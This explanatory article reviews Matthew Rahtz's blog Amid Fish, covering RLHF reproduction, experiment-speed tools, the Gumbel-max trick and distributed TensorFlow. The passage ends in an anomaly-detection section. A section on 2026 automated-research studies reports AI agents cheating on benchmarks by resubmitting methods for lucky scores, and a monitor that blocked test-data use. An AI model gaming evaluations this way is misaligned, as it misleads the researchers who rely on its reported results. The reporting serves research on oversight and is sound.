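# Matthew Rahtz's blog Amid Fish: research engineering, explanatory notebooks and a view of AI safety

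## What is Amid Fish, and who writes it?

Amid Fish is the personal blog of Matthew Rahtz, a machine learning engineer who by 2021 was working at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In December 2025 its index listed ten posts, the oldest from February 2015 and the newest from March 2021, on subjects from guitar synthesis to the history of science. Most of the later posts grew out of his work in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The best known is a long account of reproducing a research paper in that field. Only the last post, a book review, deals directly with AI safety.

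### Ten posts in six years

In the blog's first post, *JavaScript Karplus-Strong* (1 February 2015), Rahtz rebuilt a guitar synthesizer by André Michelle that he sometimes left strumming in the background. Michelle had written it in ActionScript, which would not run on Android, so Rahtz worked from the decompiled program and rewrote it in JavaScript for the browser. He calls the result an almost exact clone and gives Michelle full credit for the algorithm.

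*Karplus-Strong String Synthesis* (May 2015) explains that algorithm. The post starts with simple vibrations that sound nothing like instruments, then makes them fade over time. To Rahtz, a sine wave faded this way sounds something like a xylophone, and white noise, after a few listens, sounds a bit like a very artificial guitar. The Karplus-Strong algorithm gets closer to a real string by making some parts of the sound fade faster than others. The usual method is to loop a short burst of noise and average neighbouring values on every pass, so the high pitches fade before the low ones.

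Between these two, Rahtz wrote a post about server administration, *CFEngine Policy Servers with Docker* (2015), during an internship in the high-performance computing group at the Sanger Institute, a genomics research centre near Cambridge. CFEngine is a program that administrators use to keep the settings of many machines in line with a central policy, and the group was struggling to test changes to that policy. A full test meant copying files out of the shared repository, altering them so that CFEngine would not overwrite them, and putting them back without a mistake. A separate test server made this easier, but someone had to keep it in step with the main one, and colleagues could disrupt each other's work on it. The group solved this by automatically starting a new policy server for every branch, or separate line of changes, pushed to the repository. Each server ran in its own Docker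 container, a light, isolated environment that starts quickly. To test a change, an administrator only had to point a machine at a different server. When a reader, Nick Anderson, mentioned a CFEngine option that solved part of the problem more simply, Rahtz tried it and added the correction to the post.

Machine learning first appears on the blog in August 2015, with *Anomaly Detection with K-Means Clustering*, Rahtz's half of a workshop for the Sanger's Systems group. The post is a notebook, a document that mixes text, code and the code's output. *Getting Better at Doing Scary Things* followed on 7 December 2015.

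Rahtz's next post, *Distributed TensorFlow: A Gentle Introduction*, came almost two years later, on 22 November 2017. It explains how to split a program across several processes or machines with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. A short notice of it on the blogging site Steemit, *Distributed Tensorflow*, describes Rahtz as a master's student in neuroscience and machine learning in Switzerland. This description is second-hand, but it fits his own mentions of a university computing cluster in 2018 and a master's thesis in 2019. A second notebook, *The Humble Gumbel Distribution*, followed on 18 February 2018 and tries to explain a puzzling line in code from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT.

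Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) is dated 6 April. *Machine Learning Productivity Hacks* (2019), published on 8 March, describes small tools for speeding up experiments and opens with his struggle to fit everything in while finishing his thesis. *Book Review: The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (2021) discusses Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change. It mentions "colleagues at DeepMind", which shows that Rahtz had changed jobs. He had found an unfinished draft of the review from 2018 and published it with a few second thoughts. As of December 2025, the blog's index listed nothing newer.

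Everything on the blog about reinforcement learning dates from the years around his master's degree, apart from his second thoughts in 2021, and this limits how much can be concluded from it. The blog shows him learning the trade, largely on his own time and partly at his own expense, and contains almost nothing about how DeepMind works.

### Reinforcement learning, and learning from people's choices

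In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions based on observations, so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. One of Rahtz's test cases was Pong, an early table tennis video game. The observation is the picture on the screen, the actions move the bat, and the reward is a point won or lost. The agent learns from these rewards without being shown correct moves. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many numerical settings that change slightly in each round of training.

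Unlike Pong, many tasks don't come with a score, and for some of them, the LessWrong tutorial *DIY RLHF* points out, it may be impossible to write down a reward at all. Its example is a backflip, which a simulated leg learned from human feedback in less than an hour. A formula for a good backflip is very hard to write, but most people can say which of two attempts looks better. Rahtz reproduced *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind that describes a method based on such judgements. The method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and chatbot makers later adopted it for language models.

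*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Rahtz and Cody Wild's guide to a version of Rahtz's code that Wild later reworked, describes the procedure step by step. While the agent plays, the program cuts what the agent observes into short segments. It shows a person two of these as looping video clips, and the person types L or R for the clip with more of the wanted behaviour, E if both are equally good, or nothing if the two are incomparable. (For quick tests, the program can generate synthetic preferences instead.) The answers go into a database, and a second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from them to give higher numbers to the clips that people preferred. The agent then trains on the predicted rewards instead of the game's score. Playing, judging and predictor training run at the same time, in separate processes.

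The link between the predictor's numbers and a person's choice is a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. If the predictor gives two clips the rewards R₁ and R₂, then

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward that is one unit higher gives about 73%, and one that is three units higher gives about 95%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices in the database as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so the rewards have no natural zero, and the program rescales them to an average of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the agent.

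A run is one execution of a training program, and in this field runs are slow. Rahtz took about 10 hours to train an agent that could beat the computer at Pong, with 16 copies of the game running in parallel, or 160 hours of processor time. One successful run also doesn't prove much, because chance plays a large part in training. Near the end of the project, he repeated training that had once taught an agent to move a dot to the centre of a square, and the same settings worked in only one run out of three. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the sequence of chance events in a run. Training the Pong agent with three seeds would take 480 hours, or 20 days, of processor time.

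Researchers who use TensorFlow check on a run with TensorBoard, a browser tool that plots the measurements logged so far, such as the reward per game. Rahtz liked to have as many measurements as possible there. He also gave a serious warning that checking it can become addictive, because most visits show nothing new but an occasional one shows a very good result.

### The 2018 essay and the later life of the code

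Rahtz took on the 2017 paper as a side project, having seen people recommend reproduction as a way to build machine learning skills. He planned for 3 months, which he thought pessimistic, but needed about 8, and he spent about $850 on computing. Getting the code to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as the first implementation. He spent a couple of months on a fault with almost no visible symptoms, a failure to normalise (bring to a common scale) some of the data around the reward predictor, whose accuracy looked fine throughout. In ordinary programming he was used to testing the first idea that came to mind, but with 10-hour runs that could take up a week. He changed to "experimenting a little and thinking a lot", and sometimes went several days without starting a run. He kept a log in four parts: the specific output he was working on, his thinking out loud,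 the current runs with what he wanted to learn from each, and the results. His engineering improved a lot, but his research ability, which he had actually been aiming to improve, did not improve much. He thought that reading influential papers and writing critical analyses of them might have served him better.

Some of the essay's readers were teaching themselves the subject. One of them writes in the LessWrong post *Pong from pixels without reading "Pong from Pixels"* that they read it and an essay by Joshua Achiam while looking for their next project, and calls both very useful.

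Rahtz's code is also evidence about the original paper. Rahtz and Wild report that the code reached its milestones in Pong, the driving game Enduro and the moving-dot environment without several features the paper describes. The 2017 method trains several reward predictors and shows people the clips on which the predictions are most uncertain. In Rahtz's early experiments, training succeeded more often with randomly chosen clips, which the paper also notes for some situations. The original method collects preferences less often as training goes on, while his program collects them at a constant rate.

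He also left out an allowance for human error, the assumption that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because he could see no way to implement it that would affect the gradients, which determine how a network's settings change in training. This looks like a slip. If P is the softmax probability, the assumption replaces it with 0.9P + 0.05, which can never fall below 5%, and this limits how much a single careless answer can change the predictor. The omission evidently did not prevent training in his three environments, but they are simple, so his success is weak evidence for leaving the same features out of harder tasks.

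The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley, then made its own copy of the code in November 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Cody Wild did most of the work of restructuring the program in spring 2020. Rahtz's version was a single script with fixed options for a handful of environments and one built-in RL algorithm. Wild moved the method into a wrapper, a layer of code around an environment that can replace the environment's own reward with the predicted one. Any RL algorithm that worked with Gym, then the common interface for such environments, could now train on human preferences without special changes. The new version also lets researchers collect preferences once and train on them later, or load a reward predictor from an earlier experiment.

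Apart from the wrapper, the files remained mostly Rahtz's work. The repository's last recorded change was in July 2021. By May 2025 it had 31 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 7 copies in other people's accounts.

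## How does Rahtz reduce the time and attention that experiments take?

While Rahtz was finishing his master's thesis, a friend lent him Edmond Lau's book *The Effective Engineer*. It didn't free the extra hour a day he had hoped for, but it changed how he ran experiments. The main lesson he took from it was to invest in iteration speed, or how quickly a researcher can get from an idea to a result and on to the next idea. In practice, this means looking for recurring chores and writing tools to speed them up or automate them.

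Lau quotes Bobby Johnson, a former director of infrastructure engineering at Facebook, who had found that almost all successful people write a lot of tools. Johnson took it as a very good sign if someone's first move on a problem was to write a tool. Rahtz disagrees that this is a reason to write more tools, but doesn't say why. Presumably he objects that Johnson observed only a correlation. Good engineers may write tools because they work fast and have time to spare, in which case a weaker engineer who copied the habit would gain little. Rahtz quotes Johnson anyway because the remark made the idea stick in his mind.

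### Fetching files and watching videos

Rahtz ran his experiments on remote servers. To watch a video of an agent, he had to note where the file was, open a second terminal (a window for typed commands), copy the file to his own computer, open a file browser and find it again. With several runs this soon became tedious. He tried SSHFS, a program that can make a remote folder appear as a local one, but never got it to run well enough on his Mac.

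Rahtz worked around this with iTerm2, a Mac terminal program that can run a command when a particular string of text appears. A short script on the server prints a line with the word "rtransfer", the server's name and the file's path. iTerm2 extracts the name and path and passes them to a script on the laptop, which copies the file to a temporary folder and opens that folder. This works because everything the server prints already reaches the laptop, even though the server can't normally open a window there. However, the method depends on one Mac program, and other output containing the same string could also start a transfer.

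Rahtz often checked videos, so he wrote a variant that fetches the five most recent ones from a folder. He advises readers to tailor their scripts to whatever they spend the most time on.

Videos matter in RL because a reward curve, the plot of an agent's reward over a run, can hide what the agent is doing. Two agents could win at Pong equally often, one by following the ball and the other by repeating a single shot that the computer always misses, and their curves would look the same. Learning from human preferences makes this worse, because a high predicted reward may only mean that the agent has found behaviour the predictor overrates. Because the predictions are rescaled, a plot of them is also a poor guide to how good the agent has become. In Pong he could still check the real score, but a backflip has no score, so somebody has to watch it.

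Five clips are a small sample, though, and the newest ones mostly come from the same stage of training. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda recommends that researchers who test a hypothesis on individual cases pick them at random, because it is easy to choose flattering ones without noticing. A script that always takes the newest five doesn't sample at random, but it at least prevents picking by hand.

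### Graphs and crash alerts

Like the videos, TensorBoard was awkward to reach because it was on the server. It delivers its pages through a numbered port, which people usually reach by SSH forwarding, an encrypted link between a port on the laptop and the one on the server. With several servers, Rahtz had to remember which port belonged to which, and Docker containers complicated this. He used ngrok instead, a service that gives a local port a public web address. One script started TensorBoard and then ngrok, and an iTerm2 trigger opened the address in his browser. He could then get from a run's folder to its graphs in under ten seconds.

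Anyone who learns a public address can try to open it, which is a problem for confidential work, though hardly for a Pong curve. Rahtz was bothered more by ngrok's limit of one session at a time. If he forgot to stop it on one server, he had to work out where he had left it running. By the time he wrote the post, he had gone back to SSH forwarding for most servers. He kept the automation, which had been the useful part, by using a trigger and a few scripts to find a free port and forward it.

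Because Rahtz logged as many measurements as possible, TensorBoard took a long time to load all the graphs. Anyone keeping detailed notes then had to take screenshots of them. Rahtz recommends tbplot, which draws the graphs with Matplotlib, a standard plotting library, and saves them directly as image files. It is much faster, but in 2019 it could only draw scalar graphs, which plot a single number at each step.

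Rahtz writes that the most draining part of doing many runs with code that may have bugs is worrying that one of them has crashed. He therefore has a scheduled script on each server that periodically checks the logs and sends a message to a queue on Amazon's cloud service if a run looks broken. A program on his laptop monitors the queue and shows an alert, so he doesn't need to keep Slack or an email program open. The alerts only cover failures that the script can detect, and a crash monitor would have missed the normalisation fault in his reproduction project, for example. Because the script only sends a message when it finds a problem, getting no alert can also mean that the server is down.

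### Is 15 minutes a day worth the trouble?

Rahtz guesses that the video triggers and tbplot together save him around 15 minutes a day. Over a working year of 230 days this comes to about 57 hours. He doesn't mention how long the tools took to build, but the break-even point is easy to calculate:

working days to break even = minutes spent building / minutes saved per day

A tool that took 10 hours to build and saves 15 minutes a day makes up its building time in 40 working days. If it saves only 5 minutes a day, that takes 120 working days, more than half a working year, and many student projects would be over by then. An hour of repairs every month would use up about a fifth of the time saved at 15 minutes a day.

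People can also be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them. Simon Willison's weblog quotes an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The AI tools in that experiment are long out of date, and the time saved by fetching a file with one command instead of five steps is much easier to judge. Rahtz's figure is probably more accurate, but it is still a guess by someone who likes the tools.

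Fifteen minutes also looks small next to a 10-hour run. None of the tools makes a run shorter, so they barely change how many ideas he can test in a week. Rahtz puts less weight on the minutes than on friction. He no longer dreads checking his runs, and he thinks he focuses better because he doesn't have to stop to find data while working out what a result means. This seems the better argument, although he has no measurements for it.

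Rahtz warned in 2018 that checking TensorBoard can become addictive, and graphs that open in ten seconds make it easier to check too often. But the crash alerts remove one reason to look.

### What safety researchers advised in 2025

John Hughes and Ethan Perez wrote *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025) for people who do safety experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Perez gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight among the qualities he looks for in a collaborator.

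Much of Hughes and Perez's advice would have been familiar to Rahtz. They still recommend iTerm2, and they suggest turning frequent commands into shortcuts, a few at a time. Other chores had become easier by then. An extension for their code editor lets them edit files directly on the remote machine, which is what Rahtz had wanted SSHFS for. They follow experiments with Weights & Biases, which shows a run's measurements on a website, so they don't have to forward a port.

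Hughes and Perez also think the right amount of engineering depends on the stage of a project. In what they call de-risk mode, a researcher wants to find out quickly whether an idea could work, and does little engineering. Perez works this way about 75% of the time. He first tried many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long series of examples to get past a model's safety training, in a notebook of about 50 lines. Tests and code review come later, in "extended project mode", when one bug could mean repeating days or weeks of work. By this standard, a tool that takes 10 hours to build should wait until a project has shown some promise.

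A commenter on Hughes and Perez's post prefers to make crashes happen early instead of waiting for an alert. For example, if a program spends two minutes preparing text and then crashes in the first step of training, saving the prepared text lets each new attempt reach that step immediately. The commenter also advises people who train language models to read some of the transcripts, today's equivalent of watching the videos.

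Nanda calls the process of getting from an idea for an experiment to its results a feedback loop, a concept close to iteration speed. He says its length matters so much because a researcher usually starts a project confused and needs the result of one experiment to choose the next, so running more experiments in parallel doesn't make up for a long loop. He suggests keeping a log of one's time, because inefficiencies are hard to notice but often easy to fix. Such a log would also have given Rahtz a better figure than his guess.

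Speed also has risks, and Nanda warns that sloppy work can introduce bugs that waste more time later. He estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. Faster tools don't help much with this unless researchers use some of the time they save to look for other explanations of their results.

### Experiments run by AI agents in 2026

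In 2025 Hughes and Perez tried Devin, a $500-a-month coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs on its own). It got stuck on details such as the wrong version of Python, but they thought similar agents would probably run automated research one day. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on agents that did the whole loop of proposing a method, writing the code, training a model and using the score to choose the next attempt.

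The agents, which all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures of language models, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitoring program rejected code that used test data or copied a stronger model.

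Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so it is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. The rules also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

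The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each spent up to eight hours on an idea, and together covered seven of the failures. The agents did better on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid a researcher. Five agents running for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, excluding the graphics processors.

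Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair to the researchers. The researchers handed in one idea and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck pushes it up. But the agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 that didn't. This suggests that quick tests can replace some judgement. Rahtz's runs took 10 hours, so he had to think hard about which idea to try, whereas an agent with half-hour runs can just try the next one.

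In work of this kind, researchers no longer have to fetch files, reload graphs or worry about crashes. Slow runs are still a problem when an experiment can't be shortened. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will only appear when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

Checking results is harder to delegate. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. Honest errors may be a greater danger than cheating. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even honest agents could produce safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much of this research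 consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe. Fixed benchmarks avoid part of this problem, but somebody has to choose them.

Researchers also still have to choose what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance.

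Part of the gap comes from how models read the proposals. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of a pair could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

The human result of 77% is less solid than it looks. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no discussion, and one of the authors granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had one. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.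 The benchmark is therefore better evidence that quick judgements of research are unreliable than that people are good at them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing AI proposals with the research people went on to do. It gave agents access to a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with the field's papers from 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people took than at turning them into concrete approaches. Agreeing with other researchers isn't the same as being right, and a good idea might match no paper because everyone else had missed it. But when experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI ideas that no human paper shared received the lowest ratings.

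## How does he find out what unfamiliar code does?

Rahtz's training runs took hours, but he also worked out what pieces of code do by running experiments that took seconds. He published two of these as notebooks, *Distributed TensorFlow: A Gentle Introduction* (2017) and *The Humble Gumbel Distribution* (2018). The first starts from documentation he found too difficult, and the second from a puzzling line of code. In both he builds the smallest example that could show the behaviour, changes one thing at a time and prints the result. If he still can't explain something, he tells the reader. His 2015 post on anomaly detection was a prepared lesson, but it uses the same method. The method is quick and easy to copy, but a printout can look right when the explanation, or even the code, is wrong.

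### A strange line in OpenAI's code

While reading OpenAI's version of A2C, an RL algorithm, Rahtz came across an unfamiliar way of choosing an action. The policy network gives each possible action a logit, an unnormalised score. Programs usually turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax and then draw an action according to those probabilities. OpenAI's program skipped the softmax. For each action it drew a random number u between 0 and 1, calculated

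score = logit − log(−log(u))

and took the action with the highest score. In his notebook on Amid Fish, Rahtz writes that this sort of made sense to him, because without noise the program would pick the same action every time. But he didn't see why the noise had to go through two logarithms, or whether the actions would still come up with their softmax probabilities.

He made up a distribution over seven categories, used the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, and drew 1,000 samples at a time. He used NumPy's ordinary sampling function as a check. He then added three kinds of noise to the logits in turn and took the largest result each time.

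| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Uniform noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Normal noise | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

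Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, missed three categories. The notebook prints only six numbers for it because category 7 never came up. Rahtz doesn't explain the zeros, but they follow from the limited range of the noise. It can raise a logit, here the logarithm of a probability, by at most 1, which is the same as multiplying the probability by e, about 2.718. A category can therefore win only if its probability is above the highest one divided by e, which here is 0.23 / 2.718 = 0.085. Categories 1, 2 and 7 are all below this, so they would never come up, however many samples he drew.

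Normal noise has no upper limit, so any category can be chosen. But its standard deviation in this test was 1, compared with about 1.28 for the Gumbel noise in OpenAI's code. With too little noise, the categories with the highest logits are chosen too often. Wider normal noise would come closer to the right probabilities, but no single width gives them for every set of logits.

With 1,000 samples, chance typically moves a frequency near 0.23 by about 0.013, so the 0.30 that normal noise gave category 5 is a real distortion. Larger differences occasionally occur by chance, as when ordinary sampling gave category 7 a frequency of 0.09 instead of 0.06. The test can rule out the two wrong kinds of noise, but it can't prove that Gumbel noise is exactly right. Rahtz first writes that Gumbel noise gives "exactly the right probabilities", then adds that he means about as close as ordinary sampling.

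### Why Gumbel noise is exactly right

Rahtz couldn't come up with an intuitive explanation, so he linked to a proof in *The Gumbel-Max Trick for Discrete Distributions* (Adams, 2013). Adams fixes the score of one option, calculates the probability that all the other scores are lower, and integrates over every value the first score could take. The result simplifies to the softmax.

An intuitive explanation did exist. *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick* (2017) derives the method from competing clocks that each ring after a random time. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) uses visitors to a poster instead. If students arrive at random at a rate of 8 an hour and professors at 2 an hour, the first visitor is a student with probability 8/10. A program can therefore choose between options by giving each one an arrival rate and taking whichever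 arrives first, which is what OpenAI's line of code does.

To prove it, let xᵢ be the logit of option i and wᵢ = exp(xᵢ).

1. For a uniform u, the chance that −log(u) is greater than t is the chance that u is less than exp(−t), which is exp(−t). So −log(u) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average.
2. The score xᵢ − log(−log(u)) equals −log(Tᵢ), where Tᵢ = −log(u) / wᵢ. The option with the highest score is therefore the one with the shortest time Tᵢ.
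3. Dividing the waiting time by wᵢ makes the event wᵢ times as frequent, so the chance that Tᵢ is greater than t is exp(−wᵢt).
4. Option i comes first at time t if it arrives at that moment, with density wᵢ exp(−wᵢt), and none of the others has arrived yet. Multiplying these probabilities and integrating over all times gives

P(option i comes first) = ∫₀^∞ wᵢ exp(−(w₁ + … + wₙ)t) dt = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

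This is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the softmax.

The quantity −log(−log(u)) follows the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest of many measurements. Rahtz illustrates this with someone who records their hunger for ice cream 100 times a day for 10,000 days and notes each day's maximum. He simulated hunger with a normal distribution and then with an exponential one, and a Gumbel curve fitted the maxima both times. A reader, Varun Sudarsanan, pointed out that the exponential case needs an adjustment for the number of measurements, which matters more as that number grows. Rahtz added this to the notebook.

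### Is the trick worth using?

Rahtz saw little reason to use the trick just to draw samples. Another blogger, Tim Vieira, had pointed out that it can be much faster if the program prepares the noise in advance, but Rahtz thought it made the code too hard to read to justify using it unless sampling speed was a bottleneck. He is surely right in the case of an agent with a handful of actions in Pong.

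Language models are different because they choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. According to *DiFR* (2025), most modern programs for running them, including vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-max trick because it is more efficient on graphics processors. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) saves more time by splitting the vocabulary into blocks. The program adds the noise to each block's logits as soon as it has calculated them, and keeps only the highest score. The highest of these scores is also the highest overall, so the result is exact, and the program never has to store the full list of logits or calculate a softmax.

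Ruiz and colleagues tested this on a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. With 64 sequences at once, sampling took 6% of the time needed to calculate the logits and choose a token, compared with 28.7% for the conventional method. In complete language models, the time per token fell by up to 10%. The readability problem is also smaller here, because users of such a program never see the line.

The proof assumes that u can be any number between 0 and 1, but a computer has to round it. With 32-bit numbers, u can't get close enough to 1 for the noise to rise above about 16. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) traced a misleading result to this cut-off. The models it studied write text by filling in masked words. The missing high values made their word choices less varied than the probabilities implied, so the text scored better on a common measure of quality. With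 64-bit numbers, the variety returned to normal and the advantage disappeared. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 64-bit sampling for this reason.

Rahtz's test was very unlikely to reveal such a fault, because he drew 7,000 values for each kind of noise, and a value above the cut-off should come up only about once in ten million draws.

### Training through a random choice

Rahtz was much more enthusiastic about a variant called the Gumbel-softmax trick. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in a setting would change the result. Picking the largest score blocks them. A tiny change in a logit usually leaves the choice as it was and occasionally flips it, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. The variant replaces the pick with a softmax:

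yᵢ = exp((xᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((xⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here gᵢ is the Gumbel noise and τ is a number called the temperature. The program gets a blend of all the options instead of just one, with weights that add up to 1. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the option with the highest score. The weights change smoothly with the logits, so gradients can pass through them.

In Rahtz's example, five options sit at positions 0 to 4 under a bell-shaped curve with an adjustable mean. He gave the options values from 1 to 5 and used TensorFlow to adjust the settings so that the blend's value rose. Over five steps, the mean went from 2.00 to 2.30, 2.61, 2.91, 2.92 and 3.20. The mean changed because the gradient reached it through the random choice, which is what the example was meant to show.

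The code has two slips. Rahtz uses the heights of the bell curve as logits instead of their logarithms. At the start, the middle option therefore has a probability of about 36% and the outermost ones about 13% each, rather than the 56% and 1% of the curve he describes. He also left the five positions adjustable, so training could move them as well as the mean. Neither slip stops the gradient from getting through.

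A bigger limitation is that he left out the temperature, which is the same as setting it to 1, so the "sample" is a loose blend of the options. An agent in a game has to choose one action, and the example can't show how well a gradient calculated for a blend would train it. A Reddit user, asobolev, suggested getting a single number from the weights by multiplying each one by its option's number and adding the results. Rahtz also added this, but the number can still fall between two options.

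He found a practical use of the trick in OpenAI's *Learning to Communicate*, in which several agents develop a simple language to tell each other about landmarks. Because the choice of words was differentiable, the researchers could calculate how each agent should change its messages to earn them all more reward.

### Sharing a variable between processes

Rahtz's program for learning from human preferences runs in several processes, so the game can keep running while the person judging the clips thinks. But each process has its own memory, and the agent needs the reward predictor's latest settings to calculate its rewards.

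In his TensorFlow notebook, Rahtz tests this with one variable and two sessions. A session was the connection through which a program ran calculations in the TensorFlow of the time. At first, changing the variable in one session has no effect on the other. He then links two TensorFlow servers into a cluster and repeats the test, and the change appears in both sessions because the servers match variables by name. The full rule, according to *TF-Replicator* (Buchlovsky, Budden and colleagues, 2019), is that if two programs define a variable with the same name on the same device, TensorFlow stores only one copy.

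That copy is in the memory of a single server, so it is lost if the server dies. When a server died and restarted, Rahtz got an `AbortedError`. TensorFlow's guide, *Distributed TensorFlow*, has an example with a special kind of session that handles this error. The session can also restore the variables from a checkpoint (a copy saved to disk), which is essential for a run that takes days.

In the notebook's final example, two workers add 1 to a shared variable, ten times in all, while the program prints the variable's value. The readings are 0, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Most likely the last three additions came after the last reading, because nothing makes the program wait for the workers to finish. But the readings would look the same if TensorFlow had lost some additions. A worker reads the old value before it writes the new one, so if both workers read 4 before either writes, the result is 5 instead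 of 6. Another reading after both workers had finished would settle the question, because it would be 10 only if no additions were lost.

### In-graph or between-graph?

TensorFlow programs of this period first described a calculation as a graph and then ran it. Rahtz uses the term "in-graph replication" for running the same graph on every server, but the guide *Distributed TensorFlow* uses it for one program that builds a single graph containing a copy of the heavy calculation for each worker. The guide uses "between-graph replication" for a setup in which each worker has its own program, which builds a similar graph and shares only the parameters. Buchlovsky and colleagues draw the same distinction. By these definitions, Rahtz's examples use between-graph replication.

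Rahtz wasn't the only one to find the terms confusing. In January 2017 a Stack Overflow user called ROBOT AI asked why the guide spoke of "similar" graphs rather than identical ones. A TensorFlow developer, mrry, replied that the graphs don't have to match and that TensorFlow doesn't check whether they do. He added that the developers had tried in-graph replication first, but it was too slow for many users because one session has to control all the copies and can't keep up when there are many workers and short steps. A reader who applied Rahtz's definition to the official advice could therefore choose the slower method by mistake.

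The missing check is a more serious problem. If two processes spell a variable's name differently, TensorFlow creates two variables and reports no error. Buchlovsky and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, write that mistakes with shared state often cause silent errors, and that RL makes things harder because different processes have to do different jobs. Their system lets researchers write code much as they would for a single machine.

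The notebook's code is written for TensorFlow 1. In the current version, sessions are available only through a compatibility module, according to TensorFlow's *tf.distribute.Server* page. The code in *Day 7*, a later course lesson that reuses Rahtz's introduction, has to load this module and turn off eager execution, which runs each operation immediately instead of building a graph first. For new programs, TensorFlow offers ready-made strategies for distributing the work.

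### Looking for anomalies in a heartbeat

Rahtz wrote the 2015 post for system administrators, who want to know when a server starts behaving strangely. An alarm that goes off above a fixed value misses changes in the shape of a signal, so he shows how a program can learn which shapes are normal. His data is an electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. He chose it because its shape is so regular.

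He cuts the first 8,192 measurements into 4,081 overlapping segments of 32 and treats each segment as a point in 32-dimensional space. The k-means algorithm then sorts the points into 150 clusters. It assigns every point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres settle. Each centre is a short waveform, so the centres form a library of normal shapes.

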